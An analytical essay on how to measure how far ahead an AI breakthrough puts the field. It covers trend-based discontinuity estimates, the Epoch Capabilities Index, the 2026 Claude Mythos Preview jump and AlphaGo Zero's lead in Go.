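# How far ahead does an AI breakthrough put the field? Estimating lead times

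## What "years ahead" can mean

Histories of artificial intelligence often credit one breakthrough with moving the whole field forward by years. For example, people say AI would be years behind without the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models now use. This is a claim about lead time, meaning how much earlier something happened because of a breakthrough. It is hard to assess because "years ahead" can mean at least four different things, and the answers for a single event can range from three months to two years.

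### Four meanings in one invented case

Suppose that Lab A finds a new training method in January 2026, and that its next model scores far higher on some test than any model before it. Scores had been rising steadily until then, and at the old rate they would have reached Lab A's score in January 2028. Lab A's result is therefore two *years ahead of trend*. The research group AI Impacts uses this unit in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measuring a jump by the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Its example is a jump in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, worth a bit over five years. The calculation needs only a record of past scores and a decision about how to extend it, which AI Impacts admits is a matter of judgement. It leaves out what other researchers were doing at the time. The old methods would have taken two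 more years to reach Lab A's score, but other researchers may already have been developing a method that would have reached it sooner.

Lab A publishes its method. A rival reads the paper, trains its own model and matches the score in July 2026. The *catch-up lag* is the observed time between one group's result and a rival's match, when the rival can learn from the first group. Here it is six months. This is the only one of the four quantities that anyone can observe directly, so people quote it most often. In October 2026, for instance, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. But Lab A's rival had the paper, and even without it would have known that the result was possible, which is a large part of what a researcher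 needs to know.

Suppose that Lab A had worked on something else. Another group was close to the same idea and would have found it in January 2027. The *counterfactual delay* is how much later someone else would have made the breakthrough if the first group had not, which here is one year. This is probably what most people mean when they say that AI would be years behind. It can't be observed, because Lab A did make the discovery.

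The *lasting shift* is how much earlier the breakthrough causes the whole field to reach some later milestone, such as the first model that can do a month of programming work unaided. In the example, the shift is three months.

A year's delay in finding a method can shift later milestones by only three months, or not at all. Suppose the best models score 100 points in January 2026 under the old trend and gain 10 points a year, and the method adds 20 points once, after which the old rate resumes. With Lab A's discovery, the best models score 120 in January 2026, 130 a year later and 140 the year after that. Without it, they start at 100 and rise to 110 by January 2027, when the other group finds the method and the score jumps to 130. The two histories are identical from then on, so any milestone above 130 points arrives on the same day in both. If a three-month shift remains, it comes from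 whatever the extra year set in motion, such as follow-up research or new money. In principle, those effects could exceed the original delay if a discovery drew in enough investment.

### Compute, algorithms and the frontier

A model can score higher for two broad reasons. One is more *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which a lab raises by running more chips or running them for longer. The other is *algorithmic progress*, improvement in methods that gives the same performance with less compute. If the old method needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10²⁴, algorithmic progress has cut the compute required tenfold. Breakthroughs like the Transformer are large single steps in algorithmic progress.

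Better methods and more compute can substitute for each other, within limits. A rival that lacks the new method may still reach the same score by using ten times the compute, if it can get the chips. A result can also seem to come from a better method when it came mostly from a bigger training run. Anyone estimating a lead has to know how much of the gain came from each source, because rivals copy ideas and buy chips at quite different speeds.

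The *frontier* consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Public records track released models, so charts of the frontier omit models that labs use only internally.

Identifying a trend in the frontier requires a measure that stays useful for years. Models soon score close to 100% on individual benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and after that the scores no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

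### From test scores to months

The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into a single capability scale. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Few models have taken every test. But if some models took both an easy and a hard test, their results show how much harder the second is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

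Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores climb on either side of that point. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The second climb makes a much better headline, yet it is the same ten points of capability. This is a good reason not to read a breakthrough off a single test.

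A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI uses release dates only after the fit, when it draws a straight line through the models that set a record on release. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the line has risen by 14 points a year. For non-reasoning models, it rose by only 6 points a year. Dividing a model's distance above the line by the yearly rate converts that distance from points to years.

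Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a current example, set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line for reasoning models, extended to that date, gives about 168. At 14 points a year, the six-point difference puts Fable 5.2 roughly five months ahead of trend. At the older rate of 6 points a year, it would be a whole year ahead, so the choice of earlier rate alone more than doubles the estimate. The 90% prediction interval for a new record-setter at that date is also wide, from about 164 to 174, with Fable 5.2 at its upper edge. Bogaart and her co-writers caution that the score is just one data point.

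The index has other limits that matter for lead times. Equal gains on the index need not mean equal gains on other measures. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates scores. A highly specialised system may score low even if it excels at its one task, so a breakthrough in playing Go, for example, needs its own scale. Anthropic (2026) uses an internal variant of the index in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, and a score on that variant does not belong on Epoch AI's public line.

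### Who needs an estimate, and of which kind

A researcher deciding whether to publish a method needs to compare the counterfactual delay with the catch-up lag. If Lab A publishes, its rival has the method working by July 2026. If Lab A keeps quiet and nothing leaks, someone else finds the method in January 2027. Publishing therefore gives Lab A, or the world, six months less before someone else has the method.

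People sometimes argue that a decision hardly matters when the delay is short. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI company Conjecture calls this argument dangerous and contends that the downsides are much higher than they appear. Conjecture was criticizing the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that others would increasingly have developed a certain training technique anyway. But Christiano, replying to a critic of the post, argued that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. On that view, a short delay makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it, and the dispute is about how short the delay is.

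Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips are trying to limit rivals' training compute. They need to know the catch-up lag for a rival that can read the papers but cannot buy the hardware, and whether that lag is long enough for what they plan to do with it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland judges that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to do this alone.

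For a lab considering a pause, the lasting shift matters most, and it can be much shorter than one would expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. The company later postponed a pretraining run, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by six weeks. Lifland reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, because the rest of the lab's research continues, though he suspects that the model used for this estimate puts the delay somewhat too low.

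A rule that applies repeatedly has a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled a wait between training each new frontier model and using it for AI research. In their model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland finds delays of similar size for somewhat different milestones, but this is weak confirmation because both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Both find delays much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

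Someone who wants to credit a discoverer needs to estimate the counterfactual delay, while someone who blames a lab for bringing dangerous AI closer needs to estimate the lasting shift. The argument under Christiano's post shows how easily the two are confused. It was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The critic argued that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success and that, among other labs, only Anthropic had built the means to do it, which is evidence about the counterfactual delay. The critic also guessed that ChatGPT's effect on AI capabilities was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, which is a step towards estimating the lasting shift.

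Christiano doubted the technique's importance, thinking that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. He estimated that if $10 billion raised total AI investment by 2–5%, it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed progress by one to four weeks. The critic replied that this money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment, and so should count for perhaps three to five times as much. Even five times two weeks is only ten weeks. A much larger figure depends on the critic's further suggestion that ChatGPT may, with some small probability, have transformed the race between companies. Although both sides are guessing, they are estimating the same quantity.

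It makes sense to classify the event first, since a result that merely continues the old trend has no years ahead of trend to estimate. If the result clearly beats the trend, the next step is to convert the gain into years at the earlier rate. The third step is to estimate the counterfactual delay, which depends on who else was working on the problem and how close they were. Catch-up times offer a check on that estimate. If capable rivals needed six months with the paper in front of them, they probably weren't three months from finding the method by themselves. The last and hardest question is whether the lead lasts, so that later milestones also arrive sooner.

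## How to tell a breakthrough from steady improvement

AI companies set new records every few months, and many of these records are roughly what the existing trend predicted. A *discontinuity* is a result that lies far ahead of trend. Five questions help to decide whether a particular result qualifies:

1. Does it lie outside the plausible range of the past trend, and not merely above the best guess?
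2. Is it a *level shift*, meaning a one-time jump after which the old rate resumes, or a *slope change*, meaning a lasting change in the rate?
3. Does the jump show on several metrics?
4. Did it come from a new method, or from more money and compute?
5. Does it survive a change of baseline, the stretch of past progress that supplies the earlier rate?

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts looked at how often other technologies had progressed in jumps to judge whether AI is likely to do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, covers technologies ranging from pyramids to particle accelerators. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching online for graphs with abrupt changes.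 They then looked for measurable quantities with historical records, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

Next they estimated the earlier rate of progress. They treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, chose the period that seemed relevant, and took the average rate between its first and last points. For each new point they worked out how many years of progress it represented at that rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed:

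discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development has now raised it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

It is easy to forget to subtract the time that has passed. A model that represents six months of progress in two months is four months ahead of trend. For the same reason, AI Impacts records no discontinuity if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight.

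The researchers noted every jump of more than ten years, and separately those of more than a hundred. One of them then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. This judgment is subjective, but the method needs something like it because sparse or erratic earlier data make even the best guess unreliable. A new point can then land a century ahead of that guess without being surprising.

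Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more and judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced robust jumps of over a century. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message 2,085 years ahead of trend, and the atomic bomb put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. The two AI cases showed no jump of ten years or more, either in the ratings of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 or in the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012, cut it sharply.

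The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are weak evidence of how often technology jumps in general. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Even in this selection, robust jumps worth over a century of progress at the previous rate accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

The size of a discontinuity also needs careful interpretation, because a given jump represents more years of progress when the trend is slow. If the record in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same leap from 600 to 800 would have been a discontinuity of five years. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, because that record had hardly risen since the Egyptian pyramids. Measured against the tallest structures still standing at the time, it was 54 years ahead.

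On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. A jump equal to ten years of progress would require a model 140 points above the trend line, which is seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In a field moving this fast, the absence of ten-year jumps is weak evidence that breakthroughs don't happen, and a jump of a few months may be a large one.

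### Short baselines and the shape of the curve

AlexNet's result was obviously unusual, but its lead is hard to express in years. In ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label images, every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least 25%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three estimates of how many years of progress AlexNet's jump was worth. The jump is worth three years if one expects the error rate to fall by the same number of percentage points each year, four if one expects the logarithm of the error rate to fall steadily, and six if one expects its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate) to grow steadily. AI Impacts prefers the last two, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2%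 to 1%.

All three estimates depend on a baseline of two years of data, which gives only one year-to-year change. A slightly better winner in 2011 would have made the earlier trend steeper and AlexNet's lead shorter. AI Impacts therefore calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity is correct, but neither the three-year nor the six-year estimate is reliable. The comparison with the other teams in 2012 is better evidence that something had changed, because it doesn't depend on a trend. AlexNet beat every one of them by more than eight percentage points on the same task.

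A longer record doesn't solve the problem if the shape of the curve is in doubt. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But AI Impacts had to use Royal Navy warships to estimate the earlier trend, and their growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. Relative to that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The warship record itself contains 17 discontinuities under the usual assumptions, and none if the trend is hyperbolic.

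Analysts should therefore calculate a lead with every earlier rate of progress that a reasonable person might choose. If the lead is large at some rates and disappears at others, as it does for the warships, the evidence for a break was mostly an assumption about the curve. The evidence for AlexNet is stronger because its lead never falls below three years.

### One jump or a faster rate?

On the day a record falls, a one-time jump can look identical to the start of faster progress, although the two imply very different futures. In 1987, a new superconductor (a material that conducts electricity without resistance) raised the record temperature for superconduction by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The initial jump was large, but the faster rate that followed mattered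 more. The steamship *Great Eastern* led to no similar increase in the rate of progress.

Researchers at AI Impacts go on expecting the old rate of progress after one discontinuity, and start a new trend only after two in a row. This rule makes them slower to recognise real accelerations, but less likely to mistake one model for a lasting change in the rate of progress.

With more data, researchers can test the alternatives against each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four metrics. Two were Epoch's own capabilities index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch built the other two in the same way as its main index, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, which requires models to write working code in few attempts.

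Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each metric. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allows for both a jump and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five curved upwards at various speeds, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

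A flexible curve can nearly always be made to pass close to past data, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI instead fitted all eight curves to the models released up to a certain date and compared their errors in predicting later ones. It then added one more observation and repeated the process, using the average error over the next six months as its main score. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can be mistaken for faster progress.

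On three of the four metrics, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump (a level shift) and then a trend two to three times faster than that of other models (a slope change). On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best, and Epoch AI found no acceleration.

This is much better evidence than one surprising score. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so progress may have sped up gradually. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis that allowed a single break, found that the capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and METR's time horizon by 40% in October. OpenAI released the first reasoning models between those dates.

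The test also doesn't identify the cause. "Reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that happened within a few months. Labs let models use more compute when answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Even if the split into two groups predicts well, we can't tell from it how much each change contributed.

Agreement among three of the four metrics is less impressive than it sounds, because all three consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. A real speed-up in these areas would appear on all three metrics even if nothing else had accelerated.

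WeirdML V2 may be the exception because it gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. The test may also have missed a break, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The case for acceleration in checkable work is strong, but these four metrics don't establish whether progress has also accelerated in other kinds of work.

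Which model is ahead can depend on the metric. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the overall record on Epoch AI's index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Anyone claiming that Astra moved the field forward would therefore have to specify whether they mean mathematics, software engineering or overall performance.

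### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It appeared two months after the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Many observers wondered whether AI progress had suddenly become much faster.

The main evidence was Anthropic's variant of the capabilities index, which the company computes mostly from internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the jump, gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview, estimated from Anthropic's graph. Scores had previously been rising by 15.7 points a year, so the 8-point gain represents about six months of progress at that rate.

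The article's title comes from a second calculation. Anthropic had fitted one slope to its models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope was 4.28 times the earlier one, so two months of progress at the later rate equals 8.6 months at the earlier rate. The two results disagree because the steeper slope implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, while the graph appears to show 8. The article suggests that the error is in the readings from the graph.

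Two of those months had really passed, so the lead over trend is about four months by the first calculation and six and a half by the second. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a later Anthropic document that gives the distance directly, as 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year. That is a lead of about five months. It is probably the best of the three estimates because it uses the actual scores and doesn't assume that a new rate has begun.

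The fitted slope is the least reliable sign of a breakthrough. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios of late slope to early slope from 1.86 to 4.3. A later breakpoint spreads the same jump over a shorter time, which makes the late slope steeper. When the break falls at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview alone determines most of the late slope. A level shift will therefore look like a large change in slope if the breakpoint falls shortly before it.

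Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result changed much. It also refitted the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, because any new model might look like a break on the day it comes out. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the old trend, but with quite large error bars. There is therefore better evidence that a jump occurred than there is for any new rate of progress.

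### What the next models showed

Later models made it possible to tell a level shift from a slope change. In June 2026, Anthropic scored its next record-setting model, Claude Mythos 5, at 161.3. The company recalculates the index as it adds data, and Mythos Preview's recalculated score was 158.9. The gain was 2.4 points in about two months, or roughly 14 points a year, which is close to the old rate.

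Anthropic concluded that its models were on the same trend line as before, "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump. Mythos 5's score makes a fourfold acceleration very unlikely but does not rule out a doubling. If the slope of 67 points a year had continued, Mythos 5 should have scored about 170, well above 165.4, the top of its 95% interval. The lowest fitted slope, 29 points a year, would have put it at about 164, comfortably inside the interval.

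In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, too close to Mythos 5 to tell the two apart. Two earlier Opus models released after Mythos Preview had stayed on the old trend line, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model to rise above it. Anthropic did not interpret this as another change of slope, though it called the picture "not conclusive". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, scored right on the trend since Mythos Preview, so it did not show a second jump either.

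### Other measures of the same model

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates on Epoch AI's public index put Mythos Preview on trend, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's estimates. But a commenter on the article pointed out that the outside estimates converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, so they were not a separate measurement.

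The conversion is rough, and Todd thinks the resulting score of about 161 is slightly too high. Both results could still be right, because Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, while Epoch AI's covers the best models from any company. If Anthropic had been behind its competitors, the same model could be early by Anthropic's trend and on time by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's trend is the relevant one for a claim about the whole field.

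Cybersecurity provides stronger evidence of a departure from the trend. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Mythos Preview's jump is the clearest of those measured, since even the lower end of its interval is above the trend.

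This result was confusing at first because some testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability, and several of the first benchmarks were too easy to separate the two. Harder benchmarks and the finished version revealed the gap.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on exercises in which a model hunts for hidden "flags", and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

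Finding unknown flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for a breakthrough in it is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A breakthrough could explain this rise, but so could more spending on searches. Anthropic's programme for securing software offered participants up to $100 million worth of model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search.

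Epoch AI points to curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. One library is a small sample, but this is close to the right comparison because it shows what the new model adds after earlier tools have been used. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear.

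Anthropic had also said that the leap was in cybersecurity. Testing a model where its developer reports the most striking results will tend to show a larger lead than testing it on a task chosen beforehand. AI Impacts had the same problem when it selected technologies for their apparent jumps. The model could therefore have a seven-month lead in exploiting flaws but a smaller lead overall.

### Competing explanations for Mythos Preview

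A larger model is the simplest explanation. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. If so, Anthropic achieved a gain sooner than it otherwise would have, and it can't do so again without another unusually large increase in size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, also sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed. But he adds that the renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break in itself.

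It is unclear whether Mythos Preview's training run was unusually large for the industry. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷ operations, inferred from Anthropic's overall supply of chips. That figure is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. Mythos Preview could still have been a big step up for Anthropic, whose earlier models may have used less compute than the trend predicts.

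Anthropic may have been catching up. Todd notes that the company had been lagging on Epoch AI's index. A rapid recovery would explain why Mythos Preview looked early compared with Anthropic's own trend but ordinary compared with the field's. It would not explain the cybersecurity result, where Epoch AI compared models from several companies.

The choice of benchmarks could also have inflated the jump, and Anthropic names this as its greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, so relatively few help to pin down the model's score. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's collection contains more coding and more multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's index. Anthropic may also optimise more heavily for its internal tests than for public ones. The improvement would still be real, but narrower than a general index suggests.

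The lead could also be due to chance. Anthropic based its trend line on only eight models, and a lead in months depends on the release date. If the company had announced the same model two months later, its lead would have been three months instead of five. A pure fluke is less likely because Mythos 5 was above the old line by a similar amount. But the two models probably have much in common, and Anthropic measured both with the same index, so Mythos 5 is only partly independent evidence.

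Finally, the jump may reflect a real improvement in methods. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and says that interviews with the people involved confirmed this. It considers the details too sensitive to publish, but gave outside reviewers more information. Todd also doubts that AI assistance was responsible. He cites an outside estimate that Mythos Preview makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which he thinks would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Anthropic had only weaker models to use while it was building Mythos Preview.

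Size and better research are both plausible explanations, and both could easily have contributed. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have to train a model of the old size with the new methods, or a model of the new size with the old methods. Opus 5 may be evidence that size was not the whole explanation. If it had been, we would have expected the Opus models to stay on the old line, and by July they no longer did. But this is evidence against size only if Opus 5 was not itself much larger than earlier Opus models.

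## How to convert a gain into years: AlphaGo Zero and the Transformer

Once a result clearly beats the trend, the next step is to convert its gain into years. If the field has a long record of ratings or test scores, analysts can divide the performance gain by the previous yearly rate of improvement. If researchers have measured how much training compute a new method saves, analysts can compare that saving with the saving from an ordinary year of research. The Go program AlphaGo Zero illustrates the first method, and the Transformer illustrates the second.

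### Converting performance

The formula for performance is

years ahead = gain / yearly rate − years elapsed − years bought with extra compute

This is AI Impacts' procedure for measuring discontinuities, except for the last term, which accounts for the possibility that a program plays better only because it runs on more chips. Suppose a program gains 1,000 rating points in two years, in a field that used to gain 200 a year, and that 200 of the points come from an unusually large computer. The gain equals five years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the two years that passed and the one year due to the computer puts the new method two years ahead of trend.

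An estimate of the lead should subtract from the gain only the effect of compute beyond its usual growth. Computers were getting faster during the period used to measure the yearly rate of progress, so that rate already includes the ordinary benefit of new hardware. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, concluded from the records of chess and Go programs that hardware and better algorithms had contributed roughly equally to their improvement. Subtracting the whole effect of hardware from the gain but leaving it in the rate makes the estimated lead too short.

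Go players measure strength in two units. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player who is d points stronger should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 200-point Elo advantage is expected to win 76% of games, and one with a 230-point advantage 79%. Handicap stones also measure the gap between players. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game begins, and the gap is the number needed to make the game even. One amateur rank, or dan, is worth about one stone. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's first AlphaGo, equates one amateur dan with roughly 230 Elo points.

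Before AlphaGo, Go programs gained about one stone a year on average over decades. Grace found roughly this rate in several records, including ratings from an online Go server. Gains in individual years could be far from this average. In the Ing Cup, where the winning program played strong young humans for prizes, the handicap a program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and in another period it did not fall for three years. Hardware also varied, and teams tended to use better machines for more important competitions.

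### Christiano's estimate for Go

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were debating whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. Christiano, who thinks large jumps are rare, tried to work out how large a jump AlphaGo Zero had been. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and it learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but the paper he cites is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a later generalisation of it (*truth from zero*, 2017) that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi.

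Christiano estimated AlphaGo Zero's lead by measuring progress in handicap stones. In 2012, the best programs played at about the level of a fourth- or fifth-dan amateur. About four years later, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to extra compute, which left the gain close to the old rate of one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight more stones, which he estimated put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He thought compute explained about three of those, so he put the lead at roughly six years. He suspected that DeepMind's ratings slightly overstated the margin, but said he would still accept a lead of about five years.

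When Yudkowsky objected to the unit, Christiano did the calculation again in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which had been gaining about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of schedule

He attributed at least 2 of the 11 years to the hardware the program used during play. He added that ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, and lowered the figure to between 7 and 9 years. In a later edit, he wrote that his overall best guess was 10 years. His figures for this single event range from 5 to 11 years.

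The choice of unit explains only part of this spread. The six-year figure excludes the effect of compute, which he deducted, while the 11-year figure includes it. At 230 points per stone, 3,200 points is 13.9 stones. At one stone a year, AlphaGo Zero would be 8.9 years ahead before deducting compute, which is within his original range of seven to ten. The other two years in the 11-year figure come from using a rate of 200 points a year instead of 230, a difference well within the uncertainty of the old data.

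Christiano's baseline can also show when the lead appeared. Google DeepMind (2017) gave approximate ratings of 1,900 for Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, 3,100 for the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, and 3,700 for the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero was rated above 5,000. If the best programs were rated 1,900 in 2012 and gained 200 points a year, the Fan Hui version was two years ahead of trend, the Lee Sedol version five and AlphaGo Zero about 11, before any deduction for hardware. On these assumptions, more than half of the lead appeared after the Lee Sedol match.

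### How much did hardware buy?

DeepMind ran the first AlphaGo on two computers of very different sizes, which provides a check on the deduction for hardware. Silver and colleagues report that a version with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips won 77% of its games against a version with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. A 77% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points. Using a computer more than twenty times as large therefore added roughly one year of progress at the old rate, which agrees with the one stone that Christiano deducted for the first AlphaGo.

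Earlier programs gained more from each doubling of hardware. Grace reports around 100 Elo points per doubling, declining as the programs used more compute. AlphaGo gained 210 points from a little over four doublings, only about half as much per doubling. *performance trends in ai* (2017) also finds that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced roughly linear growth in Elo, or less. Even at 100 points per doubling, a gain of 3,200 points would take 32 doublings, or about four billion times as much hardware. Most of AlphaGo Zero's gain must have come from better methods, and a deduction of two or three years seems about right.

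### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring the jump in stones. He argued that Elo was the obvious metric, and that someone looking back at a surprising event can usually find another unit that makes it look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that programs had reached fifth dan by 2012, and thought that going from there to the top professional rank in four years was an enormous leap.

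Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that Grace had chosen this unit for her graph showing one stone a year before AlphaGo existed. That is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but it doesn't settle whether a point, or a stone, means the same thing at every level of play. If it doesn't, dividing a gain among superhuman programs by a rate of progress measured on amateur-level ones gives a number with no clear meaning.

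At the amateur end, handicap stones and rating points agree fairly well. Silver and colleagues gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, or free moves, in every game, and AlphaGo still won 77% of the time. A 77% win rate is worth almost another stone, so the gap was about five stones. By rating, the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, or 5.2 stones.

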